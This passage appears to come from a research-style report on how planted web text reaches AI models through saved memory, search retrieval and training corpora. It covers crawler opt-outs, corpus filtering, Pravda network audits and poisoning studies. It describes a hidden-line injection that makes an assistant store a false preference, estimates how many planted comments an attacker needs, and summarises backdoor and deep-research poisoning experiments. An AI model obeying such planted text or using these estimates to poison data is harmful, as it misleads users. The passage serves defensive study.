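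An assistant's saved memory can last even longer than a page in an index. Some assistants keep notes about a user and add them to the context of later conversations. MITRE lists poisoning these notes under Persistence, and explains that users normally create them in conversation, for example by asking the assistant to remember a preference. A web page can also create them through indirect prompt injection.

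Suppose the hidden line on the kettle page tells AI assistants to remember that the user prefers Quellbrook kettles. A shopper's assistant fetches the page, follows the line and saves a note, m. Three months later the page is gone, and the shopper asks for kettle advice with search switched off. The answer is a draw from

p(y | q, nothing retrieved, m; θ)

with the same weights as before. By its dates, this looks like a training-time attack, since the attacker acted months before the harm appeared and the page no longer exists. By the process that took the text in, it is an inference-time attack, because the line entered through retrieval and the assistant's ordinary note-taking did the rest. Someone who saw only the answer could easily conclude that the model had learned about Quellbrook in training.

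The places where the influence can stay differ in whom they affect and in what gets rid of it:

| Where the influence stays | Who may get a bad answer | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The people in one conversation | The end of the conversation |
| Saved memory | One user, in later conversations | Deletion of the note |
| Search index | Anyone whose question matches the page | An updated index, or a block on the site |
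| Weights | Anyone who asks that model a relevant question | Retraining or replacement of the model |

The conversation in the top row can be long and include many people. MITRE gives the example of an assistant in a shared Slack channel, where one person's malicious message can affect the answers everyone else gets.

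## How one crawl can serve both search and training

AI companies fetch web pages to collect training data, build a search index, or answer a question a user has just asked. Some run a separate program for each purpose, while others use a single crawler for search and training. A planted page that a company fetched for its search tool may therefore also be available for training its next model.

### Who fetches a page

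Each program gives websites a name, known as its user agent. Site owners can set rules for each name in robots.txt, a plain text file that lists which programs may visit which pages. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guides to their programs:

| Purpose | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting possible training data | GPTBot | ClaudeBot |
| Building or improving search results | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot |
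| Opening a page for a user's question | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User |

The programs in the last row open pages during a conversation. If a shopper asks about the Quellbrook, ChatGPT-User may open the kettle page. OpenAI warns site owners that robots.txt rules may not apply to these visits, because a user started them. The trade news site PPC Land reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed its earlier wording about compliance. Anthropic, by contrast, committed in February 2026 to having all three of its programs follow robots.txt.

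A site that blocks GPTBot and ClaudeBot but allows CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, can still end up in a training corpus, because a developer using Common Crawl's archive may never check the site's rules for other crawlers.

### One crawl for two uses

OpenAI lets a site accept its search crawler and refuse its training crawler. If the site allows both, OpenAI says it "may use the results from just one crawl for both use cases" to avoid fetching pages twice. One stored copy of the kettle page could then go into both the search index I and the data for T, the training of a later model.

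OpenAI says it "may" share a crawl but doesn't disclose how often it does, and a page available for training can still be filtered out. The possibility of sharing still makes server logs harder to interpret. If the site allows both bots and the kettle page's log shows a visit from OAI-SearchBot but none from GPTBot, OpenAI may still have a copy it could train on.

A site without a robots.txt file meets OpenAI's condition by default, because crawlers treat it as open to all. In July 2025, Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, found that only 37% of the top 10,000 domains on its network had the file.

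### Google-Extended

Google uses one crawler, Googlebot, for both search and training. Google-Extended is a name that site owners can put in robots.txt, not a second crawler. According to Temso's guide to AI crawlers, Google's existing crawlers fetch the pages, and a rule for Google-Extended controls what Google may do with the copies.

In 2024, the Financial Times and Google disagreed about the scope of that rule. The newspaper told a committee of Britain's House of Lords that Google-Extended covered only training, so a publisher could keep its articles out of retrieval-augmented generation only by leaving Google Search. Google's *Response to Financial Times letter of 18th October* (2024) called this inaccurate. Google wrote that blocking Google-Extended keeps a site out of the training of future models for the Gemini apps and Vertex AI, its service for developers. It said the block also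 keeps the site out of "grounding" in those products, its term for supplying a model with retrieved sources.

However, the same letter says that the controls for ordinary search also apply to AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results. The Financial Times was therefore wrong about Gemini but had a point about Search, because a publisher could block Google-Extended and Google could still use text from its pages in a summary. Google has since introduced a separate control for AI Overviews. According to PPC Land, it appeared on 3 June 2026, the day the UK's competition regulator imposed binding rules on how Google treats publishers. The control applies only to whole domains, and page-level controls are due in March 2027.

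Google says that blocking Google-Extended doesn't remove a site from Search. Search Engine Journal reported that Google later said the setting isn't a ranking signal either. But a publisher can't use Google-Extended to let Gemini cite its articles while opting out of training.

### Cloudflare's rules for mixed-use crawlers

More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare's network, so its rules affect what crawlers can reach. In *Your site, your rules* (July 2026), Lee and Becker sorted AI traffic into Search, Agent and Training, where Agent means software acting for a user in real time. They classified Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot as combining search with training. They argued that small sites had to let these crawlers take their pages for training or risk disappearing from search results. They urged companies to run separate crawlers, and announced that from 15 September any Cloudflare customer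 who blocked Training would block all three crawlers.

That would have cut many sites off from Google, and Cloudflare backed away from it in two steps. In August, Lee, in *Say it once*, introduced a setting that writes a no-training request into robots.txt but lets a mixed-use crawler keep visiting for search. The crawler's operator has to meet four conditions:

- It respects a no-training preference in robots.txt.
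- It gives sites a way to opt out of AI summaries.
- It shows site owners, address by address, which pages were available for training, along with figures on search results.
- It shows publicly that refusing training doesn't hurt a site's ordinary search results.

*Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) describes the second step, which came on 15 September. Cloudflare labelled the Google, Microsoft and Apple crawlers "Accountable" and lets them keep visiting sites that choose "Disallow AI Training". That setting blocks training-only crawlers, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. About 17% of Cloudflare sites had been blocking training, and Cloudflare converted those blocks into "Disallow AI Training" requests. Customers can still choose a full block, which now stops Googlebot entirely, including for search.

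Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the arrangement as a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026) reports that Google and Apple already honoured training opt-outs at the time, while Microsoft's support for the robots.txt rule was still pending. Microsoft is aiming for early 2027. Cloudflare's first condition required compliance, but it seems to have accepted a promise from Microsoft instead. The third condition looked just as demanding, because PPC Land found in August that no major operator gave sites a page-by-page account of what it had taken for training.

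Rijo points out that an Accountable crawler still fetches the page. Whether the page then goes into training depends on the operator keeping its word.

### How a site can accept search and refuse training

Robots.txt was designed to control visits. It can keep a crawler away from a page, but originally it had no way to express what the crawler's owner may do with a copy. Cloudflare (2025) proposed three signals for this:

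| Signal | Use it covers | Route for planted text |
|---|---|---|
| search | Building an index and showing links with short excerpts | None directly |
| ai-input | Putting the page into a model's input, as in RAG | Retrieval |
| ai-train | Training or fine-tuning a model | Training |

A site that wants search traffic but refuses training would publish these lines:

```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
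Allow: /
```

The asterisk applies the example to every crawler. The example omits ai-input, so it sets no preference about retrieval. Cloudflare added the same two signals on more than 3.8 million domains, for customers who had already asked it to manage their robots.txt, and left ai-input blank because it didn't want to guess. Definitions of "search" vary. The signal excludes AI-generated summaries, but the Search category that Lee and Becker introduced a year later covers any collecting of pages to answer future questions about them.

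A competing signal appeared on 30 October 2026. In *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, Kelley proposes that a site name a purpose in robots.txt where it would normally name a crawler, so that one rule can refuse training by every company that recognises it. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for the proposal, which is an individual draft, not an agreed standard. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, notes that Kelley works at Anthropic and that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, had begun its own effort nearly two years earlier.

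The companies are also adopting the signal at different speeds. Anthropic began recognising it on 30 October, although a rule that names ClaudeBot still takes priority over it. OpenAI plans to support it "in the coming months", according to *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Microsoft will stop accepting its older opt-out, the page labels NoArchive and NoCache, on 1 March 2027. Google will apply the new signal to both Gemini grounding and training, so publishers still won't be able to accept one and refuse the other.

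Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, stresses that publishers must rely on companies to honour the opt-out signal. Some operators ignore even the older rules. PPC Land reports that TollBit, which measures bot traffic, found 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reaching addresses that sites had disallowed.

### Why opt-outs don't stop a planter

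Opt-outs let site owners withhold their pages. Whoever wrote the kettle page owns the site and wants every crawler to visit, so even a crawler that honors every opt-out would still collect the page.

Permissive crawler rules aren't evidence of planting, either. Lee gives the example of an online shop that may want crawlers to take everything for training, so that chatbots will suggest its products to someone looking for a sofa. An honest furniture shop and the inventor of the Quellbrook could publish identical robots.txt files. New Cloudflare customers who don't depend on advertising start with no AI blocks, so the inventor wouldn't need to change a setting.

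Text planted on other people's sites is a partial exception. If someone praises the Quellbrook in a comment under a newspaper article, the newspaper's rules apply to the comment. When the newspaper refuses to let its pages be used for training, companies that comply leave out the comment along with the articles. The planter can get around this by posting on a site that allows training.

Opt-outs may even make things slightly worse, because they remove genuine pages and leave the planted ones. Suppose one page in 1,000 on some subject is planted. If 17% of the genuine pages opt out of training, the planted share rises negligibly, to about one in 830. If 80% opt out, it rises to about one in 200. The 80% figure is invented, but it could be closer than 17% to the real rate on a subject that news publishers mostly cover. The number of planted pages stays the same, and nobody has measured whether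 their larger share has changed what any model learned.

Sites that block AI crawlers can also lose traffic. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. A planter who allows every crawler avoids that loss.

### Hours for search, months for training

The retrieval route can work almost at once, since a program such as ChatGPT-User can read a page while a user waits if it has the address. A search index takes longer. OpenAI tells site owners that its search results can take about 24 hours to reflect a change to robots.txt. That figure doesn't cover new pages, but Germain's hot dog article changed chatbots' answers within a day.

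The training route is slower because it depends on the next crawl and then on a new model. For example, a page published on 20 June 2026 just missed Common Crawl's June crawl. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's crawler guide gives a typical time from crawl to model.

This delay gives an embarrassed author, or a web host that finds the page, some time to remove it. How much depends on how often crawlers visit. Suppose a page stays online for d days, and a crawler comes at unpredictable moments, once every n days on average. The chance of at least one visit is then

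1 − e^(−d/n)

One hypothetical crawler collects training data and visits about once a month. Another visits daily for search, and its owner also keeps the copies for training.

| Time online | Training crawler, every 30 days | Shared crawler, every day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 63% |
| 7 days | 21% | 99.9% |
| 90 days | 95% | Almost 100% |

Real crawlers visit well-known sites far more often than obscure ones, so the exact percentages mean little. But the comparison does show that when search and training share a crawl, the visit that puts a planted page into the search index also makes the copy available for training. If the crawlers were separate, the page might affect a search tool's answers for a week and disappear before any training crawler arrived.

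Deleting the page before any crawler fetches it keeps its text out of training data, unless somebody has copied the text elsewhere. Deleting it afterwards may be too late, because the company that crawled it could still have a copy. Common Crawl's older archives also remain available, and developers may build a training corpus from them years later.

Similarly, an opt-out added late may not cover pages that were already collected. Anthropic treats a block on ClaudeBot as a request to exclude the site's "future materials" from training, and makes no such promise about pages it collected earlier. A newspaper that blocks ClaudeBot after finding planted comments on its site can't assume that those comments are gone from the corpus. A developer could still remove them before training, but only if it knew they were there.

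### What the companies don't disclose

OpenAI's and Anthropic's guides list the programs that may visit a site and the purpose of each, but not the pages each company kept for training. A site owner can see a crawler's visit in the server log but can't tell whether the copied page passed the company's filters or went into a particular model. The page-by-page reports that Cloudflare asked for wouldn't show this either, because they would cover only which pages were available for training.

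Pages that a chatbot opens during a conversation are even harder to trace. OpenAI says it doesn't train on pages collected by OAI-AdsBot, which checks pages that advertisers submit. It makes no such statement about ChatGPT-User, which opens pages during conversations, and doesn't specify whether it keeps the text. Anthropic's guide leaves the same question open for Claude-User. These omissions aren't evidence that either company trains on the pages, but a site owner who has blocked GPTBot can't tell from OpenAI's guide what happens to a page that ChatGPT-User opens. The page's text might also remain in the saved conversation.

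## What survives between a web page and a training corpus

Developers throw away most of what crawlers collect. The big AI companies keep their filters private, but several open-corpus teams have published theirs along with document counts, so we can estimate how likely a planted text is to survive filtering.

### From archive to corpus

The losses start with the crawl. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the organisation usually archives a random selection of a site's pages. Its crawler gives priority to addresses on sites close to the well-linked core of the web, so a new site that nobody links to starts near the bottom of the ranking. Replying to Thrush (2022), *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, the engineer Sebastian Nagel said that the same ranking limits how many addresses each domain can contribute.

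The developers of Dolma 3 took 104 of Common Crawl's archives, ending on 31 December 2024. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the models they trained on the corpus, describes their filters. The developers counted each capture of a page as a separate document, so a page that the crawler saved in ten different months starts out as ten documents.

| Stage | What it removes | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
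| Text extraction | Menus, footers and page code | 252.6 billion |
| Rules of thumb and language filter | Blocklisted sites, spam phrases, very short or long pages, pages not in English | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicate removal | Copies that differ only in details such as a header | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated-passage removal | Long passages that occur in many documents | 9.7 billion |

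About 4% of the documents remain at this point, and a quality filter then removes more.

**Text extraction** turns a page's HTML into plain text, and the choice of software greatly affects what survives. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports about 100 billion tokens from each crawl when all the text in the HTML was kept, and 45 billion with a tool that looks for the main text. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three popular extractors on the same pages and applied the same filters afterwards. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, 61% survived with only one. One of the three, jusText, generally drops tables, so a kettle page that mentioned its award only in a table would lose the claim. The hidden line of white text would probably survive, because these tools work from the page's code and mostly ignore colour.

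**Language filtering** uses a small classifier to estimate the probability that a text is in English. FineWeb's developers kept documents that scored at least 65%, which were about 40% of the total. The other 60% became the source material for *FineWeb2* (2025), a corpus of other languages. A French page planted by the Pravda network therefore drops out of an English corpus but can still enter a multilingual one.

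**Deduplication** starts with exact copies. Software computes a short code, or hash, from each text, and identical texts get identical hashes. In *CuraWeb* (2026), this step alone cut 184.9 billion English documents to 41.4 billion. To find near-duplicates, software measures how much texts overlap. From each group of near-identical documents, Dolma 3's developers kept the one with the latest crawl date. They then removed repeats of passages that were at least 500 bytes long, or roughly 80 words.

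Some developers, including FineWeb's, deduplicate each crawl separately, so an unchanged kettle page that Common Crawl archived in six different months could appear in FineWeb six times. It would appear in Dolma 3 at most once, before any deliberate repetition. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb and FineWeb2, of which only 58 million would remain after deduplication across the whole collection.

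**Quality filtering** can be a misleading name. In Dolma 3, a high quality score means that a page resembles sample chatbot answers, chat transcripts and plain-language explanations, which the developers trained a classifier to distinguish from ordinary web text. They sorted pages into 24 topics, then dropped the lowest-scoring pages in each topic and repeated the highest-scoring ones. In one example from their report, the bottom 40% is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times. A planted page with a high score could therefore gain influence at this stage.

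A false claim lowers the score only if it makes the page read less like the good examples. Graf and colleagues tested a page with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. It scored about 0.003, well above the 0.00001 threshold for its topic. Competently written news about a kettle award should also pass fairly easily.

### The odds for a planted comment

Graf and colleagues combined these losses in an analysis they call HalfLife. It estimates the inclusion probability, the chance that a piece of planted text ends up in a finished training corpus:

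P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

A page is injectable if an outsider can add text to it, and captured if the added text remains after crawling and extraction. The last term is the chance that a captured page passes the developer's filters. Each probability applies only to pages that passed the previous step.

The researchers worked this out for comments under articles and blog posts. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4% of them. In the archived copies, they replaced real comments with planted ones, which were short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the same extractor that Dolma 3's developers had used, and 71.9% of the planted comments came through. Dolma 3's filters passed 5.5% of the pages that remained. That gives

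0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The 5.5% is the share of pages that passed three successive filters. The first applied rules of thumb about length, symbols, repetition and blocklisted addresses, and passed 28.8% of pages. The English filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of the rest. The researchers also tried deduplicating whole documents, but this made no difference because the comments appeared under different articles.

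Suppose an attacker wants 250 planted comments in the corpus, the number of documents that was enough for a backdoor in the experiment mentioned earlier. Dividing 250 by the inclusion probability gives about 186,000 attempts:

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages the attacker tries | | 186,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 6,300 |
| Extractor keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 4,500 |
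| Page passes the rules of thumb | 28.8% | 1,300 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 530 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

In most of these attempts, the attacker's software finds no comment section and stops. The attacker has to post only about 6,300 comments, a small task for automated software.

The filters also apply to the whole page, most of which the attacker didn't write. With their original comments, 7.2% of the pages passed, not much more than the 5.5% that passed with planted ones. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite planted comments over several rounds using the filters' results as feedback, but the survival rate didn't significantly improve. Choosing better pages should help more than writing better comments, and an attacker could do this by running the public filters first and commenting only on pages that already pass. If a planted comment never makes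 a failing page pass, about 76% of these pages (5.5 divided by 7.2) would still pass with the comment added. Allowing for comments lost in extraction, the attacker would need around 460 posts for 250 to survive. Nobody has tried this, and the calculation from the published figures is rough, but it suggests that 6,300 is a high estimate for a careful attacker.

Repeating the same comment wouldn't hurt the campaign much either. A comment of 37.5 words is around 225 bytes, and Dolma 3's developers only removed repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, so the same comment could appear under thousands of articles without being removed at that step.

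Reaching 0.13% of a crawl means planting a comment on every page that has comments, or about 71 million pages in a crawl the size of June's. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is a larger share than Wikipedia's 0.067% of Dolma 3, but that comparison makes the attack sound easier than it is.

### How far to trust the 0.13%

To avoid harming real sites, the researchers simulated the comments by editing archived copies of pages, and posted live comments only on test sites they had set up. Real sites have moderators, spam filters and logins. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment features, only 84,429, or 23%, let people post without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would need about 820,000 attempts for 250 comments to survive, though still about 6,300 successful posts.

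The calculation also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already archived, whereas a real comment has to stay up until the next crawl that includes the page. The formula's P(captured) term could cover this, but the 71.9% measures only extraction. Both omissions make the estimate overstate the attacker's chance of success, while the assumption that the attacker picks pages at random makes it understate that chance.

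The 0.13% figure is not a property of comments in general. A different pipeline would give a different figure, and we can't predict whether it would be higher or lower. Dolma 3's filters are one open example, and results from Li, Gardner and colleagues suggest that even changing the extractor could replace much of the surviving set. A developer could also strip comments before extraction, as Graf and colleagues recommend, which would bring P(captured) close to zero.

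### Why advertisements fail

Graf and colleagues found no text adverts in more than a million slots for automated advertising networks on 330,567 archived pages. Almost 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advert appears only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run them. Advertising might otherwise be an easier way to get planted text into the archive, because anyone can pay to put text on thousands of other people's pages.

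The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most ad slots filled, but about three-quarters of them held the advert in a separate frame, whose contents the browser keeps apart from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% had text in the page itself, but all of it was either Google's automatic topic links or stray code, and none came from an advertiser. For adverts, P(injectable) is high but P(captured) is practically zero, so their product is also practically zero.

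The result doesn't cover sponsored articles, which publishers post on their own sites like any other article. If the inventor of the Quellbrook paid a kitchen magazine to run one, a crawler could read it as easily as it reads the magazine's recipes.

### Pages the planter owns

The 0.13% doesn't apply to the kettle page either, because the page has large advantages over a comment. Its author doesn't need anyone's permission to add text, so P(injectable) is 1. The claim is in the main text, which extractors try to keep. The author can also run the public filters before publishing and rewrite the page until it passes.

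The disadvantage is getting crawled. A comment under a popular article benefits from all the links that lead to the article, while a new kettle site may have none. For a page of one's own, the formula becomes

P(include) = P(crawled) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

Graf and colleagues give no figures for this case. The first factor could be tiny for an obscure site, and the other two are probably much higher than for a comment.

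Comments scattered over 6,300 sites are hard to find and remove, but a developer can exclude all the owned pages on a website with one line in a blocklist. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the developers of a model for European languages removed the Pravda network's domains from their data in every language, citing EU sanctions as a legal reason. They also filtered Russian-language pages by topic, and acknowledge that this may have reduced the model's knowledge of Russian society and culture.

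The usual filters let state propaganda through in bulk when nobody blocks the outlets' own sites. Li, Haider and colleagues found 8.26 million English pages from Russian state-controlled media in FineWeb after all its filtering. These established outlets have human readers and many incoming links, so their success is weak evidence of how a new kettle site would do.

The same researchers found that outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of the English state-media pages in FineWeb in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Part of this rise depends on labelling, because they applied 2025 labels to every year, which put American outlets such as Voice of America in the controlled group. With 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%. The researchers attribute the sharp increase after late 2024 to independent publishers opting out of crawling, since pages from those publishers fell several-fold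 while pages from controlled outlets changed far less. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) similarly found that 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. State media as a whole made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of each FineWeb crawl.

Blocklists also miss text that spreads to unlisted sites, such as an article reprinted from a government domain. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* looked for Chinese state-coordinated text in CulturaX, another open corpus, by comparing sequences of five words, a method that can catch an article on any site that reprints it. Such text made up 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia.

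### Pravda in the archive

DFRLab's April 2026 audit is the most direct evidence about planted content and training data. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for articles from the Pravda network's English-language site and found 37 as of November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site grew even faster, so the crawler was capturing only a sample of its articles.

Forty thousand pages is a tiny fraction of the roughly two billion in a single crawl. If they survived at Dolma 3's average rate, about 1,500 would be left before quality filtering. English news articles should survive at a higher rate, because the average includes all the pages removed for being in other languages, but the network often reposts the same article, which would lower its rate. Dolma 3 can't contain many of these pages, because its web text ends in December 2024, when Common Crawl had only just begun to archive the site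 in quantity.

DFRLab also tested whether propaganda had reached a model's weights. The investigators used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has been pretrained but not fine-tuned into a chatbot, so it continues whatever text it gets. They entered the opening of a known article and checked whether the model produced the rest. A long word-for-word match is very unlikely by chance, so it's good evidence that the model trained on the text.

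| Material | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| RT article on supposed US biolabs in Ukraine, January 2023 | Archived at least 17 times in 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News", a site in Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | Not reproduced |
| Articles on Glassbridge, a group of Chinese PR firms' websites | Empty shells in the pages checked | Not reproduced |
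| Press releases distributed through Glassbridge sites | Readable text | One reproduced almost word for word |
| Pravda network | About 40,000 English pages by November 2025 | No meaningful test possible |

The last row matters most. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles. The audit therefore shows that Pravda text is in the archive, but not that it is in any model's weights. DFRLab writes that training data "has already been compromised", which is fair for the RT article but goes beyond the evidence on Pravda.

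The RT result is convincing, though limited. DFRLab thinks the model memorised the article because Common Crawl had archived it so often. That may be right, but exact deduplication would reduce 17 identical captures to one, and Meta does its own deduplication. Copies on other websites, with different text around them, would explain the memorisation at least as well.

The Doppelgänger result is harder to interpret. DFRLab takes it as a sign that being in the archive doesn't guarantee being in the training data. That is true, since developers discard so much, but the test can't establish it. A model may be unable to recite an article it trained on, yet it might still have absorbed some of the article's claims.

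Glassbridge failed because its sites load their articles with JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser, so Common Crawl had saved the pages without the articles. The press releases were in the HTML, and the model could complete one about a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary on the Iraq War. It could also give the phone numbers of companies that had advertised this way.

### Which features help on both routes

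Whoever planted the kettle page would like it to work in search and in training. Some design choices serve both purposes:

| Feature | Retrieval route | Training route |
|---|---|---|
| Open sitemap | Helps search crawlers find pages | Helps Common Crawl find pages |
| Text in plain HTML | Readable by every assistant | Readable by Common Crawl |
| Links from established sites | Tend to raise search ranking | Raise crawl priority |
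| Text loaded by script | Fails with most assistants | Fails in Common Crawl |
| Identical copies on many sites | More pages for a search tool to find | Deduplication removes most of them |
| Freshness | Helps a lot with news | Helps very little |

The first three are ordinary good practice for any website. A page with all its text in the HTML works best for both routes and is the cheapest to make.

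Most AI assistants don't run a page's scripts when they retrieve it, so they miss any text that loads that way. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested the search services of four AI companies and the apps of ten for *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, and report that none read text available only through JavaScript. Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Render Your JavaScript when Grounding?* describes a smaller test, with one prompt for each of 12 assistants. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and four others answered from the plain HTML, but DeepSeek, ERNIE, Qwen, Kimi and Mistral gave a number that they could have got only by running the script. The two tests contradict each other on DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral, perhaps because the services changed between the tests. Either way, planted text that loads by script doesn't reach the biggest Western chatbots. The training crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic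 didn't run scripts either when the web hosting company Vercel examined them for *The rise of the AI crawler*.

The two routes differ most in how they handle mass duplication. If a search tool finds the same false story on five Pravda sites, all five copies can go into the context and appear to confirm one another. Deduplication across a whole corpus would leave only one. Rewording gets around this, and so does translation, because Polish and Spanish versions of the same article share almost no sequences of words. The network presumably translates its articles to reach more countries, but this also makes them harder to deduplicate.

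Freshness helps with search, but changes to a page may not reach answers right away. Chen and colleagues changed their test pages and found that OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's services could keep answering from a stored copy for 30 minutes to a day or more. A page's age hardly matters for training, as long as the page stays online until a crawler visits it.

One small exception follows from how Dolma 3's developers removed near-duplicates. Suppose Common Crawl archives a newspaper article in March, someone adds a comment praising the Quellbrook in April, and the crawler returns in May. The two captures are nearly identical, so the developers would keep the later one, with the comment. If a moderator then deletes the comment and the crawler returns in June, the June capture, without the comment, would replace the May one.

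## What the same text does in a prompt and in the weights

A single planted page can be enough to change a model's answer when it is in the prompt. When the page is in the training data, it may not change the model's answers, because its effect depends on how much similar text the corpus contains, how much text contradicts it, and how the developer trains the model afterwards.

### One document in a prompt

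Zou and colleagues could make a system name Tim Cook as head of OpenAI with only five texts. But they knew each question in advance and put their texts straight into the collection, advantages that most people who plant content lack.

A deep-research agent is a program in which a language model plans a series of searches, reads the results, searches again and writes a long report with citations. It should be harder to fool, because a false page competes with many others. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested two open-source agents on 100 research tasks, running each agent on three language models. For every task, they picked a false conclusion, generated documents that supported it and added them to the search results.

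No report adopted the false conclusion without the documents, but 54.7% did with one document. A report counted only if it endorsed the conclusion, not if it just quoted or refuted it. More documents made little difference, as the rate was 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five.

A document's position in the search results hardly mattered either, but its timing did. Documents that arrived just before the agent wrote its report succeeded 85.5% of the time, compared with 40.5% for those that were there from the start. Agents that saw the false claim early had time to find better information. Documents styled as scientific papers succeeded more often than social media posts (61.0% against 37.5%), and documents from prestigious institutions did better than those from obscure ones.

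The researchers had kept a document only if five language models with search tools all judged it misleading. Three of those models also ran the agents, so a model could build a report on a document that it had recognised as misleading when asked to check it.

Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. The researchers couldn't alter its web search, so they supplied the documents as the user's own files. An agent may trust a user's files more than a stranger's web page, in which case these figures overstate the effect of planted web content.

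### A comment that research agents find

Zhu and colleagues put their documents where the agents would look, so they didn't test how hard it is for a planted document to be found. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and restaurants, through three open-source agents and recorded every page the searches returned. Between 17% and 23% of the addresses were on sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. For nearly every topic, at least one such page came up repeatedly for differently worded questions, so an agent may run dozens of searches and still keep retrieving the same thread.

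The researchers then simulated a comment on one frequently returned page per topic. They changed nothing on the live web. Their software sat between the agent and the search service, and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the short extract that accompanied the page. If a search didn't return the page, the agent never saw the added words. The chance that a report names the invented product is therefore

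P(named) = P(page returned) × P(named, given that the page is returned)

| Agent | Page returned | Named, if returned | Named, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38–51% of reports cite the planted text. That range comes from the middle column of the results, which covers only runs where the search returned the page. Across all reports, the figure is 22–37%, which is still high for one planted sentence.

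In another test, the agents read whole Reddit threads instead of short extracts. The planted text was then at most 4% of what they retrieved, but they named the product in 30–53% of the reports for which they had retrieved that text. The rate also varied by subject. An invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 45–100% of the reports whose searches returned it, depending on the agent, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in 0–30%. The researchers suspect that the language model handles unknown coins more cautiously, though there were only a few reports per topic.

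After a draft of the paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognised that people were already trying this on their forum. The researchers responded by simulating comments that promoted a nonexistent supplement. Of 460 reports on questions adapted from such forums, 10% named it.

These rates probably don't transfer directly to commercial products. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, and the simulated comments weren't moderated. The researchers didn't attack closed systems, because that would have meant planting text on the real web. They found that 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations went to user-written pages, compared with 0.4% (3 of 748) for OpenAI's Deep Research, so a comment that works on one product may never be retrieved by another.

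### What the 250 documents did

No single document has such a strong position in training. The best-known figure for how many documents it takes to poison a model is 250, from Souly, Rando and colleagues' *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, or weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then a string of random tokens.

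The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, and the trigger made the models write gibberish. It worked on the largest models even though they were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models very hard to poison.

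The researchers taught models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase and, in a second set of experiments, to switch from English to German after one. They never tried to teach a model a false claim, so their results don't show that 250 web pages can make a chatbot repeat one. A trigger phrase hardly occurs in the rest of the corpus, so clean text, however much there is, gives the model almost no evidence about what should follow it. This is probably why the number of documents needed for a backdoor could stay constant. A claim that Marseille is the capital of France would compete with the many pages that say Paris is, which is a reason to expect a different result for false claims about well-known subjects.

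Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives realistic fine-tuning. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

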